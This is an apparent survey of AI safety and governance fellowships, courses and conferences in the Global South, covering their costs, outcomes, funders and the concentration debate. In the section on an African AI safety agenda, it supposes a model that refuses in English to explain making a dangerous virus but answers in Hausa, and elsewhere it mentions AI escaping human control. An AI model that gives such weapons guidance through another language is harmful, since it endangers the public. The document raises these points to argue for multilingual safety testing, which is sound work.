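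The 2026 list was closer to an African regulator's work than the 2025 list. The seven areas in ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* include advice for African policymakers, the effect of EU law on the Global South, protection for whistleblowers, and the law on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Fellows could collect evidence on what AI was already doing in African countries, or test whether a model helped people with surveillance and censorship. The word "existential" appears several times in the 2025 document but not in this one.

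ILINA kept its original concern, though. It asked for policy advice that served the aims of AI safety, and one area, on how AI might harm people in the Global South, covered only harms that wouldn't occur without the most advanced systems. A project on a simple credit-scoring program that turns down street traders would probably not qualify there, even if the program hurt a lot of people. The change seems to be mainly in where fellows look for evidence and whom they try to advise. That alone makes the fellowship more useful to someone who plans to stay in Africa.

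### How the stipends compare

ILINA raised its stipend from $3,500 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2026, but also lengthened the project period from about three months to four. The table gives each fellowship's pay per 40 hours of work. ILINA's rate is based on the minimum of 20 hours a week and excludes the time fellows spend on the seminar.

| Fellowship | Stipend | Place | Pay per 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
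| ILINA, 2024 | $3,500 | Mostly at home | About $580 |
| ILINA, 2026 | $5,000 | Mostly at home | About $580 |
| Cooperative AI, 2026 | $3,000 a month, plus housing and meals | Cape Town | About $690 |
| GovAI, London | £12,000 for 12 weeks | London | £1,000 |
| AI Alignment Foundation, 2026 | $12,000 for 8 weeks | At home | $1,500 |
| GovAI, Washington | $21,000 for 12 weeks | Washington | $1,750 |

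ILINA's hourly pay therefore hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, and it is about a third of what GovAI pays in Washington. The gap in living standards is smaller because rent is lower in Nairobi. Comparing ILINA's pay with that of GovAI's London fellowship also overstates the gap in living standards.

The fairest comparison is with another remote programme, the AI Alignment Foundation's fellowship, which AE Studio advertises in *AIAF Fellowship 2026*. It pays more than twice ILINA's rate. The fellowship is aimed at applicants with a strong background in machine learning, so it competes with ILINA much more for programmers than for lawyers.

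On Manifund, the ILINA Program asked for funding to pay each junior fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships on AI risk, and to cover travel to conferences. Over the 2026 project period, the stipend would come to nearly $1,400 per 40 hours. The same $12,000 would pay more than two fellows at the existing rate. Whether the increase is worth it depends on how many good candidates turn ILINA down, or do the work badly because they need a second job. If few do, ILINA could help more people by keeping the current stipend and adding places.

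### AI Safety South Africa and the Cape Town fellowship

Leo Hyams founded AI Safety South Africa to get more people working on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, according to Hyams's profile on Manifund. The group has close ties to effective altruism. Its operations generalist, Imaan Khadir, also directs Effective Altruism South Africa and used to teach for BlueDot Impact. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave AI Safety South Africa $117,000 for general support, and the UK's AI Security Institute awarded it $134,000 for research on how to test AI systems.

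Before 2026 the group mostly ran courses, including two with more than 100 participants each. By autumn 2025 Hyams had helped at least ten people decide to move their careers into AI safety. One became a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, and others published papers at leading conferences.

AI Safety South Africa's largest project so far is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The group ran the three-month programme with the University of Cape Town and two research nonprofits, one of which, the Cooperative AI Foundation, provided much of the funding. Mentors came from institutions including Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. One pair of fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in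 a debate. Another fellow tested whether agents withhold private information when they should.

More than 1,000 people applied to the fellowship, and the organisers accepted about one in 100. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised places for 12 fellows, but the final group had ten. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

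The organisers had promised at least 30 per cent of the places to South Africans. The ten fellows came from eight countries, so at most three were South African, unless some fellows counted for two countries. If the organisers kept their promise, three fellows were South African, one was Sudanese and six came from outside Africa. Taking most fellows from outside Africa fits the organisers' aim of making Cape Town an international hub, but it limits what the fellowship did for people elsewhere on the continent.

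#### What a place cost

AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46 per cent, accommodation 10 per cent and research managers 9 per cent. The rest covered meals, travel, computing, an opening retreat, administration and a reserve. By comparison, GovAI pays a fellow in Washington $21,000, which doesn't include its spending on supervision or office space.

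The $20,500 was a planned figure, and the final cost per fellow could have been higher, because a smaller group shares expenses such as research managers, office space and the retreat among fewer people. Cape Town would still be cheaper than Washington even if the organisers had gone well over budget.

Raising the money was harder than finding applicants. In autumn 2025 the organisers could pay for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, because they thought six were too few to learn much from one another. Their appeal on Manifund raised $2,530, about an eighth of the cost of one place. Larger funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, made up most of the difference.

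#### Researchers whom visa rules keep out

One of the organisers' arguments for Cape Town is that it gives researchers an option when visa rules keep them out of other countries. The argument is strongest for people who would otherwise go to the United States. For example, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative requires applicants to its spring fellowship to have a US work permit before they can take part (*Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*).

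The argument is weaker for Britain. GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa for its London fellows, and ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England, offers visa support and a £10,000 stipend. In South Africa, according to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, another AI-written listing on the opportunities board, fellows from abroad had to come on visitor visas. The organisers couldn't sponsor these visas but helped with extensions. To test the argument, the organisers could ask each foreign fellow whether they had tried to go to Britain or America first and what had stopped them.

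Luísa, the Brazilian law graduate, could have applied, since the organisers welcomed people at any career stage and the group included someone from Brazil. But most of the research was technical, and she would have met few policymakers from Brasília during three months in Cape Town.

PIBBSS, a partner in the first programme, brings researchers from fields such as biology and philosophy into AI safety. It had held its summer fellowship in London but planned its first winter fellowship in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027, which suggests that others find the location attractive. The winter fellowship has about 20 places, on the same $3,000 a month with free accommodation. It is open to people from all countries but is aimed at those with doctorates or similar research experience, so it offers little to a recent graduate in Cape Town.

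### A camp and a volunteer course

Condor, which also works in Latin America, held a camp in South Africa in November 2024 to introduce talented students to AI safety. It surveyed them before and after the camp about what might keep them from entering the field. Condor reported 24 participants on Manifund, but its survey percentages match a group of 25.

| Obstacle | People naming it before | People naming it after |
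|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 | 8 |
| Lack of contacts | 11 | 9 |
| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 |
| Lack of funding | 5 | 10 |

Fewer students worried about their knowledge after the camp, as one would hope. The number worried about contacts fell by only two, which could easily be chance. The number worried about funding doubled, perhaps because students had learned how few people would pay them to work in the field. If so, the camp gave them a more accurate picture of their prospects, which may be more useful to a 21-year-old than encouragement.

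About a third of the participants later applied for entry-level programmes, such as Anthropic's fellowship. All of them passed the initial screening, and two people (8 per cent of the whole group) reached the later stages. Six participants worked on starting the first AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Participants rated the camp 4.71 out of 5, but some of the other ratings come from only about 18 people, and those who enjoyed it least may not have answered.

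AI Safety East Africa had fewer resources, and its co-founders paid for everything themselves. Volunteers started it in 2025 to teach technical AI safety and AI governance online and through local contacts in countries including Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan. More than 150 people applied, but the volunteers only had time to teach 40, of whom 22 finished.

On Manifund, AI Safety East Africa asked for between $500 and $5,000. The smaller amount would pay for communication tools and administration, and the larger one would also help learners finish stalled research projects. $5,000 is the amount of one ILINA stipend, or about a quarter of the cost of a place in Cape Town. The group warned that it might become inactive without funding. Small volunteer groups are risky to fund because they depend on two or three people who can leave at any time, but it would cost a donor very little to find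 out whether this one lasts.

#### What results like these can support

Of 40 learners, 22 completed the course, or 55 per cent. Even if they were a random sample of the people the course might reach, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 40 to 70 per cent. Two of 24 people reached the later stages of an application, which gives a range of about 1 to 27 per cent. These numbers are not a sound basis for deciding that one programme works better than another. The organisers also reported the results themselves while asking for money, and none of them followed a similar group of people who didn't take part.

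The reports are better evidence that people in East and Southern Africa want this training. Applicants outnumbered places almost four to one in one case and about 100 to one in another, although many of the Cape Town applicants lived elsewhere. The reports also show that local organisers can run a course or a fellowship, and roughly what it costs. The bad news in them deserves extra weight, because a group raising money has little reason to invent it. Condor reported that funding worries had doubled, and AI Safety East Africa reported that almost half its learners hadn't finished.

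### Programmes outside effective altruism

The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes an organisation with 13 staff that grew out of work on human rights and inequality. The Canadian and British governments fund its main projects through their development budgets. In 2025 and early 2026 it ran certificate courses with three South African universities. A week-long course covers AI and human rights, a five-week course covers ethics and policy, and the newest, a series of ten lectures, covers AI's effects on African economies. More than 150 people have taken the centre's courses and training. It also planned a free online course for 200 people and received more than 1,000 registrations.

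It also offers research experience. It recruited more than 150 researchers around the world, from over 1,000 applicants, to compile its Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern AI. It accepted roughly one in seven applicants, a far higher rate than the Cape Town fellowship or GovAI. The work is narrower, since researchers collect and check evidence about a country and don't choose their own question. But someone who has spent months documenting Ghana's AI rules knows things that a Ghanaian ministry would find useful.

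The centre also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from five African countries, India and Indonesia, and its staff sit on national and regional advisory bodies. An organisation set up to warn about catastrophic risk would probably need years to build similar connections with officials.

Google paid for the first run of the centre's economics course and partnered with the centre on a project to train African data protection authorities, some of which may have to regulate Google. Meta and the Gates Foundation have also been partners. This doesn't show that any company influenced what the centre taught, just as Horizon's funding doesn't show that donors directed its fellows in Congress. But both arrangements raise the concern that funders could have influence, so people who object to one should also examine the other.

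*RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship at Research ICT Africa, a think tank, for four researchers who have, or are studying for, a doctorate from a university in Southern Africa. The fellows help develop the organisation's framework for studying whether AI is just, and contribute to its conference. The fellowship is a way for academics to move into policy. A recent graduate would do better to apply to ILINA, or to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship*, a four-month programme at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

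### Two ideas of AI safety

People in these programmes often use the word "safety" for different problems. In June 2025 the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab hosted a discussion about what safety means in Africa and whose safety is at stake. The university's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) presents this as an alternative to the usual worries about killer robots and threats to humanity. At the launch of a new research hub that year, researcher Chinasa Okolo said mainstream AI safety often excluded "the lived realities of the Global South", according to UCT News' *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025).

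Jobs are a good example of what those worries leave out. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's count, and many African countries have tried to attract call centres and other outsourced office work. AI is getting better at this work, and MTN, a large African telecoms company, already uses a chatbot to answer customers. If companies in rich countries no longer need the cheap labour, African countries could lose a route to growth that others have used. That would be very bad even if nobody died, but a programme that looks only for catastrophes might not study it.

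Data and bias are other common subjects. Companies train most leading models on Western text and images, and the models may work badly for people who speak Amharic or have no formal credit history. In one test of facial analysis software, the error rate was 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women. Harms like these have identifiable victims, who can complain to a regulator or sue. Thirty-six of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws, so public bodies already need staff who understand the subject. For a graduate who wants to stay in Africa, work on data and bias therefore has a practical advantage over work on catastrophic risk, where most of the well-known employers are abroad.

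#### The case that governments neglect the larger risks

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, argue that African governments pay too little attention to AI safety, particularly to risks that could take longer to develop. They distinguish "proximate" risks (present harms such as disinformation) from "structural" risks (the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced AI that escapes human control). They rated each government's attention to development and to safety using 35 speeches and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, and AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union.

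Every strategy strongly emphasised development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies got a high rating for safety, and six countries' got a low one. Governments that discussed risks mostly discussed proximate ones. Leaders' public statements can also differ from their governments' written strategies. Ethiopia's strategy got a fairly high rating for safety, but its leaders' statements got a low one. The prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, told an audience, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

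A government without enough electricity or clinics could say in its defence that it has more urgent problems. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this, but reply that many of the harms are already happening and that early decisions about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. Their reply is more convincing about dependence on foreign companies than about loss of control over AI, because a finance ministry can choose a different supplier this year but can't do much about how a company in San Francisco trains its next model. Iluobe and Selvan themselves say that structural risks need international coordination.

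Their ratings are also the judgements of two people, and the categories are hard to separate. The raters count platform power and "data colonialism", which appear in Kenya's strategy, as proximate concerns. But both are partly about a few foreign companies having too much control, which is close to the raters' own definition of structural risk. African governments may therefore be thinking about some of these problems more than the ratings suggest, but in terms of colonialism and economic independence rather than AI safety.

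#### An agenda both sides signed

Some of the people who hold these views already work together. Abungu of ILINA co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams, Florido and colleagues, 2025) with, among others, several staff of the Global Center on AI Governance, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, and Jonathan Shock, whose AI institute at the University of Cape Town helped run the Cooperative AI fellowship. The paper treats abuse of women online, unreliable medical software, job losses and electronic waste as safety problems. It also cites Chege's work at ILINA on whether the African Union's AI strategy contains real safety measures.

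The paper reports little official activity to build on. In an index with data up to November 2023, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any evidence of work on making AI safe, accurate and reliable. Only Kenya had a government policy, some government action on it and active groups outside government. It was also the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The paper notes that much of the research on AI safety in Africa comes from Africans living abroad, universities and civil society, so governments would have people to hire if they wanted to catch up.

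The paper proposes a human rights approach to AI safety, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum at the African Union. In a webinar about the paper that September, speakers connected the risks to weak cybersecurity and limited knowledge of data and AI, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

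The two agendas overlap most in the plans for the institute and the language tests. The institute would study local harms, but it is also meant to get enough computing power to test the most advanced models and to investigate large-scale risks. Tests in African languages could also serve both agendas. For example, a test might show that a model refuses to explain in English how to make a dangerous virus but answers the same question in Hausa. That result would matter both to a researcher who cares about unequal treatment and to one who cares about pandemics.

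The new African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security may become a version of this institute. Shock and the Global Center's Rachel Adams lead the hub, which has Canadian and British funding. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship hoped that some fellows would find positions there. The hub is working with community organisations to compile a register of the harms AI does to women and girls, one of its main projects so far.

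Cooperation will be harder when money runs short. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and thorough testing of an advanced model takes a lot of computing time. An institute that could afford only one large study a year would have to choose between, say, automated lending in Nigeria and biological weapons. The lending study could change a regulator's decision within months. The weapons study would matter more if it found a danger American and British testers had missed, but they have far more staff and computers and might well find any such danger first.

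## Latin America, India and Southeast Asia

Programmes in Latin America, India and Southeast Asia can prepare people for jobs in London, Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area, or build up research, groups and policy work at home. Preparing people to leave brings results sooner because the jobs already exist. In *Geographic diversity in EA*, a 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter counted 15 jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 336 in richer countries in the top category on 80,000 Hours' job board. Building local work takes longer and depends on funders staying interested, but it gives someone who finishes a course in Bogotá or Manila a way to continue without a visa.

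### Condor's camps for Brazilian students

Condor has run three residential camps in Brazil for talented university students. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 for them, and its *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records another of $652,465. The camps originally covered existential risk in general, but Condor has since focused on AI safety.

Some of the students come from a very select group. The Brazilian university FGV sent seven to one camp, all scholarship holders at its School of Applied Mathematics. Luísa, the law graduate in Recife, would be a poor fit for a camp aimed at undergraduates. Condor also helped run a ten-day bootcamp for people in Brazil and neighbouring countries, but *ML4Good Brasil applications open* asked for some coding experience.

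Condor Camp published its Brazilian results in *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, an appeal for money to run a camp there. It reported that 4 per cent of alumni were in AI safety positions, such as research assistant at GovAI. Another 23 per cent had done some AI safety research, and 25 per cent were organising groups or events for others interested in the field. The appeal doesn't give the number of alumni, but if each camp had about 25 students, 4 per cent would be three people.

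At the latest camp, 82 per cent of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it. People find this hard to judge about themselves, and strong mathematics students at a prestigious university would have had other opportunities.

Condor's stated aim is to supply the international field with people from the Global South, so it mainly prepares people for jobs abroad. Its results so far look more local. Two alumni wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of an AI model produce its answers, and started a class on it at FGV. About six times as many alumni were organising others as had a position in the field. That helps recruit the next students, but some of them will eventually need jobs.

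### Carreras con Impacto and a hackathon in Bogotá

Carreras con Impacto ("careers with impact") teaches students across Latin America about catastrophic risks, and most of its mentees present their projects in Spanish. *Carreras con Impacto* (SMalagon, Alvarado and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-hour online course on choosing a career and a 16-hour one on catastrophic risks. Students can then propose a project, such as a research paper or a policy proposal. Selected students work on their projects for at least ten hours a week over 14 weeks, with support from a mentor.

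| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications for the online courses | 1,449 |
| Accepted | 351 |
| Finished | About 236 |
| Project proposals | 62 |
| Projects accepted | 10 |

Fewer than one in 100 applications led to a mentored project. According to *Carreras con Impacto*, 72.7 per cent of mentees wouldn't have done their project without the programme, and 63.6 per cent wouldn't have learned about catastrophic risks or how to compare problems. Those percentages match eight and seven out of 11 people, so one different answer would change either figure by about nine points.

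Only three of the ten projects were about AI. One drew lessons for Latin America from the EU's protection of biometric data, and another assessed an American scheme for sharing computing power with researchers. Most of the mentees' next steps were in the region. One joined a course on tracking bacterial diseases in Costa Rica, and two attracted interest from Latin American biosecurity networks. Carreras con Impacto therefore seems to help people work in Latin America more than it prepares them to leave, although it reported these results soon after the projects ended. In August 2024 it was still looking for money to operate for another year and to start a research training programme with UNAM, Mexico's national university.

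Two of the mentees, Jose Gelves and Fernando Avalos, co-founded an AI safety group in Colombia. In mid-2026 Gelves organised the Bogotá site of an international AI safety hackathon run by the research organisation Apart. Gelves (2026) reports in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that 179 people applied for about 40 places. Gelves accepted around 60, expecting some to drop out, and 33 came. They had 48 hours to write a short research report, and most had never done AI safety research.

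Some teams chose subjects that a researcher in London would be less likely to think of. One compiled data on drone attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia. Another tested AI models for bias in transitional justice, which deals with crimes committed during a conflict. Apart reserved three prizes for Latin America, and two went to projects from Bogotá, including the drone project. The winners competed only against teams from their own region, but three of Bogotá's 11 reports also ranked in the top 5 per cent of all 216.

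The hackathon cost about $3,430, or $104 per person. Condor's week-long camp in South Africa cost about $2,540 per person, but the hackathon's figure is lower partly because it excludes Gelves's unpaid work and the prizes and judging, which Apart covered centrally. Gelves concludes that the organiser's time, rather than talent or money, limited this kind of work. But Gelves organised around a full-time job and was asking for funding to do it full time, so time was short partly because there was no money for a salary.

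The group's efforts in Colombia still rely on people and programmes elsewhere. Gelves writes that the country's best technical AI safety researchers are few and mostly live abroad, and the strongest technical mentors took part online. Afterwards, Gelves encouraged participants to take BlueDot's courses and apply to a conference in New York.

Paid policy work in the region has been similarly short of money. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (now ORCG), a Spanish-language organisation that researches catastrophic risks, hired a team to study food security, pandemic detection and AI regulation. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* explained that it had only enough money to start with food security. ORCG later published a policy brief on how Latin American farming could cope with a sudden loss of sunlight, and was trying to get South American governments to use it. An employer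 like this would be close to ideal for Luísa if it could afford to hire someone to work on AI.

### Manila: a national group that lost its main funder

Kate Lupango, Tanya Quijano and Brian Tan founded EA Philippines in November 2018. It helped start student groups at the country's top three universities, and more than 300 people completed an introductory course with EA Philippines or one of those groups. In March 2023 EA Philippines received $45,311 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the movement. The money paid for the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for six months.

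That August the fund said it was very short of money and didn't expect to renew the grant. It didn't evaluate the group's work in depth because it thought even a good evaluation wouldn't change the decision. In *EA Philippines needs your help*, the new directors, Ackary and Bonoan (2024), asked for $43,000 to run the group for a year, with hourly pay 40 per cent lower than before.

*EA Philippines Progress Report Briefer* lists about $53,500 raised for the year to March 2025, of which about $43,800 came from the Meta Charity Funding Circle, a group of donors. EA Philippines spent about half of the total, which was less than a third of the annual rate of its 2023 grant. It still taught 34 people in an introductory course and helped start a group in Davao, in the south of the country. Its ten social events drew an average of 13 people, so the active core may be quite small.

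EA Philippines mainly develops work in the Philippines. Ackary and Bonoan counted at least 14 organisations in the country with links to effective altruism, though few of them work on AI. One tests mental health programmes for teenagers, and another campaigns for farmed animals. Quijano manages a $16 million policy programme at the Australian Embassy. The group chose these examples for a funding appeal, where a member who had emigrated would have been less useful to mention. But organisations in Manila are easier to verify than survey answers about changed plans, and they can employ other people.

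#### Technical training at WhiteBox Research

The main exception is WhiteBox Research, which Tan co-founded in August 2023 with Clark Urzo and Kriz Tahimic. It offers a free, part-time fellowship in Manila on mechanistic interpretability, with eight-hour Saturday sessions. According to WhiteBox Research, 53 people applied for the first round and 13 got in, with an average age of 21. After about two months of training, ten went on to three months of guided research, most with mentors from abroad. Fellows who finish receive about $178.

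WhiteBox chose Manila partly because living there is cheap, many people speak English and visas are easy to get. It hoped eventually to fly in people from across Southeast Asia. It wanted its fellows to make progress on open research problems, some to keep up at least ten hours a week of study or research, and a few to get jobs, grants or places in research programmes such as MATS. Fellows can do much of this from Manila, but most of the field's employers are elsewhere, so those who want a permanent job may have to leave. While the first round was still running, WhiteBox reported that five fellows had won prizes at Apart's hackathons and been invited to do more research with Apart. That report was too early to show whether any fellows got jobs.

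The first round of WhiteBox Research's AI interpretability fellowship had $72,490 in funding, or about $5,600 for each person accepted. WhiteBox wanted another $136,240 to continue until May 2025. One group of donors had turned it down and another had shown no interest. WhiteBox later wrote the *WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship Primer (Cohort 2)* for applicants, so it at least planned a second round.

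#### Training people who already work in government

AI Safety Asia is a nonprofit founded in 2024 that works on governance. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* describes its pilot fellowship, a 12-week programme for junior researchers and government staff that starts with the Philippines and Indonesia. This is the clearest case of training for local work in the region, since a civil servant in Jakarta can use the course without changing employer. AI Safety Asia also published a report with the Brookings Institution, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025).

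A newer group, AI Safety Diliman, planned to present the projects from its first governance programme in Quezon City in May 2026. The projects dealt with how AI affects public debate, work and the law in the Philippines. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), the organisers wanted rules suited to the country. Neither programme has published figures on what its participants did next, so the case for them depends on their design.

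### India: fellowships abroad and a summit at home

Impact Academy's fellowship prepares people to leave their home countries more directly than any programme in Manila or Bogotá. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes three to six months of fully funded research, in person at a partner organisation, for people from any country who have exceptional ability in science or engineering. andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications* names five partners, none based in India, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Mila institute in Quebec and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The launch announcement came before the research began, so it can't show how many fellows found jobs or went home afterwards.

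Impact Academy also helped set up Axiom Futures in India. In June 2024 Axiom Futures launched an online careers course and a two-month, full-time fellowship, with mentors from leading institutions, for Indians who wanted to become AI safety researchers. The two programmes could work well together, letting people test their interest before they leave India. A law or public policy graduate in Delhi would get little from either, because both look for technical ability.

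In *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)*, AI Safety India announced a free, ten-week online course for beginners that included ethics and governance. There is some demand for coordination among people already working in India, since 107 had signed up for BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, which had three places left.

#### Whether the summit created jobs

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. There is no good evidence so far that it increased the number of AI governance jobs in the country.

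Some of the best local opportunities came before the summit, so it can't have created them, though it may have drawn attention to the work. In December 2024 the government's IndiaAI programme invited proposals for work on safe and trusted AI. It received more than 400 and chose five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. By June 2025 India also had an AI safety institute, and andpurpose.world's *IndiaAI Safety Institute* advertised a call connected with it.

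The summit's clearest effects on AI safety were diplomatic. AI Safety Asia sought $60,000 for a 55-minute session with ministers, a confidential memo and follow-up calls. The session was to cover how Asian governments should respond to an AI emergency, and the group wanted the project to produce three or four proposals, at least one with senior government support. In March, AI Safety Asia (2026) reported holding one discussion on cross-border emergencies and another to launch the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that speakers at a separate meeting in New Delhi included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD.

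If governments set up joint projects after these talks, the projects will need staff, and some of the jobs could be in India. The number of permanent posts at the safety institute, and how many go to people without a technical degree, would be a better guide to local careers than the list of speakers.

### Regional conferences

Conferences let people outside the hubs meet employers and mentors without moving. The Centre for Effective Altruism organises the largest ones, called EA Global. Local members organise regional EAGx conferences with the Centre's money and support, and there are also one-day EA Summits. The table combines EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* calendars for 2025 and 2026.

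| Region | September to December 2025 | August to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Summit in Bogotá | Summits in Santiago and Buenos Aires |
| India | EAGxIndia | EAGxIndia, New Delhi |
| Southeast Asia | Summit in the Philippines, EAGxSingapore | EAGxSingapore |

The calendars list no EAGx in Latin America in either period, but they don't cover whole years, and the region had one in 2024. *EAGxLATAM 2024 retrospective* reports that 30 per cent of the people who rated the conference thought it was more than ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Answers like this show enthusiasm, but hardly anyone can estimate such a ratio.

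Summits can be much cheaper than EA Global and EAGx events, which cost between $500 and $2,000 per person. The first national conference in Brazil, held in São Paulo in June 2024, had 220 attendees and cost about $45 per person (Arruda 2024, *AEBr 2024 Summit Retrospective*). A summit probably attracts fewer foreign employers, but Luísa could attend one in São Paulo in her own language and without a passport.

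#### Travel money and visas

Getting to a regional conference can still be expensive. EAGxCDMX, a conference in Mexico City, offered up to $250 to people from elsewhere in Mexico, $400 from Colombia, Venezuela and Central America, $600 from Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia, and $800 from the Southern Cone, the far south of South America. The list doesn't name Brazil, so Luísa would have had to ask which limit applied to her.

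EA Global's *EAGxSingapore 2026* advertised 250 places, with priority for people from Southeast and East Asia. At least 69 Filipinos attended the 2024 conference in Singapore, and fewer would probably have gone to London. Financial support for the Singapore conference varies with where people live, and organisers advise applying early because money is limited. EA Global's *Travel and Accommodation Support* warns applicants not to make plans that depend on getting a grant. People without savings may therefore have to wait for a decision while fares rise.

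Conferences usually reimburse attendees for travel, but rules on international payments make this impractical for people living in India, according to EA Global's *EAGxIndia 2026*. The organisers instead put them in touch with a travel agent who helps book their journeys. This also spares attendees from paying the full cost in advance, which could help people in other countries too.

EAGxIndia's organisers can write a letter supporting a visa application, but they don't advise on the process and pay visa fees only in exceptional cases. A regional conference avoids some visa problems by being closer to home, but an Indian who meets an employer there and then gets a job offer in London still faces them.

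EAGxIndia's programme catered both for people who wanted to leave India and for those who wanted to stay. It advertised sessions on building a career from South Asia and a fair where attendees could meet employers, funders and fellowship organisers. Counting how many attendees later took jobs in India and how many moved abroad would show which was more common.

### Grants to national groups

The Centre for Effective Altruism has also paid people to run local groups since 2018, through its Community Building Grants. In 2021 it narrowed the programme, mostly to places that already had the most highly engaged members. India was the only country it was confident about adding for its growth potential. Groups elsewhere had to apply to the Infrastructure Fund. As a result, EA Philippines, which had a Community Building Grant until the end of 2021, came to depend on that fund.

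By September 2023 the programme funded 15 groups, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *How to join the program*. India's was the only one in Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The 2026 list has 11 groups. It no longer includes Canada, the Czech Republic, the UK or an online group for people without a local one, and it has AI Safety India in place of a general Indian group. The only grant in these regions now goes to a group that works on AI, which has less to offer people in India who care more about other problems, such as tuberculosis.

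Naomi N (2026), in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, announced that EA Funds, another part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, would take over grant decisions. The Centre also stopped most of its other support for these groups, such as regular calls with organisers, to concentrate on projects that could grow more easily. Some organisers had asked for more guidance. Losing this support will probably hurt most where organisers have few experienced people nearby to ask.

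Naomi N confirmed that the programme remains closed to new applicants. A general effective altruism group in Bogotá or Jakarta can still ask the Centre for help with running costs, or apply to the Infrastructure Fund for an organiser's salary. Favouring places with many members makes it more likely that a paid organiser will have people to work with. But paid organisers also attract members, so the policy tends to keep the money where it already goes and gives the Centre little evidence of what the same salary could achieve in a new city.

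## The argument over geographic concentration

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether it matters that so much of their work happens in a few Western cities. They often conflate three complaints: that capable people miss out because of where they live (access), that people with similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes (judgement), and that decisions about advanced AI will affect people who had no say in them (legitimacy). Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If GovAI moved twenty talented Kenyans to London, access would improve and its research might too, but Kenya would have no more say over AI than before.

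### Questions from Colombia

Aristizábal's 2020 post from Colombia, *Geographic diversity in EA*, consists mostly of questions that a largely Western community may have had little reason to ask. When the peso is weak, should a Colombian give to charities priced in dollars or to local ones? Do national averages hide regions of Colombia that are poorer than cities in much poorer countries? Could the movement appeal to family ties and national pride, which persuade many Colombians to give, instead of asking everyone to think like a sceptical individualist?

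The question most relevant to AI was about neglectedness. Aristizábal pointed out that women's participation in government gets a lot of attention in rich countries and much less in poorer ones, so a cause that looks crowded from Oxford can still be neglected in Bogotá. Policy careers in general might also matter more where institutions have more room to improve.

The usual formula for comparing problems can account for this. Suppose a Colombian ministry's decisions matter a hundredth as much for AI risk as the US government's, and that 300 people work on American AI policy for every one who works on Colombia's. If progress is equally easy in both places, an extra person in Bogotá does three times as much good as one in Washington. If the ministry's decisions matter only a thousandth as much, that person does about a third as much good. I invented these numbers for illustration, but people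 who disagree about concentration often disagree about the real value of one of them.

One commenter replied that neglectedness is only a proxy for what extra effort would achieve, and may be a poor guide for campaigns to change a whole system, which can achieve little until they reach a tipping point. One person in a Colombian ministry might likewise achieve little alone. Another commenter supported Aristizábal, saying they had found no policy advice from 80,000 Hours that suited someone starting a civil service career in Brazil, a situation close to Luísa's.

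Aristizábal also wanted to hear more views on AI safety from poorer countries, because AI might widen inequality between and within countries. African researchers have since set out such views in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* and elsewhere.

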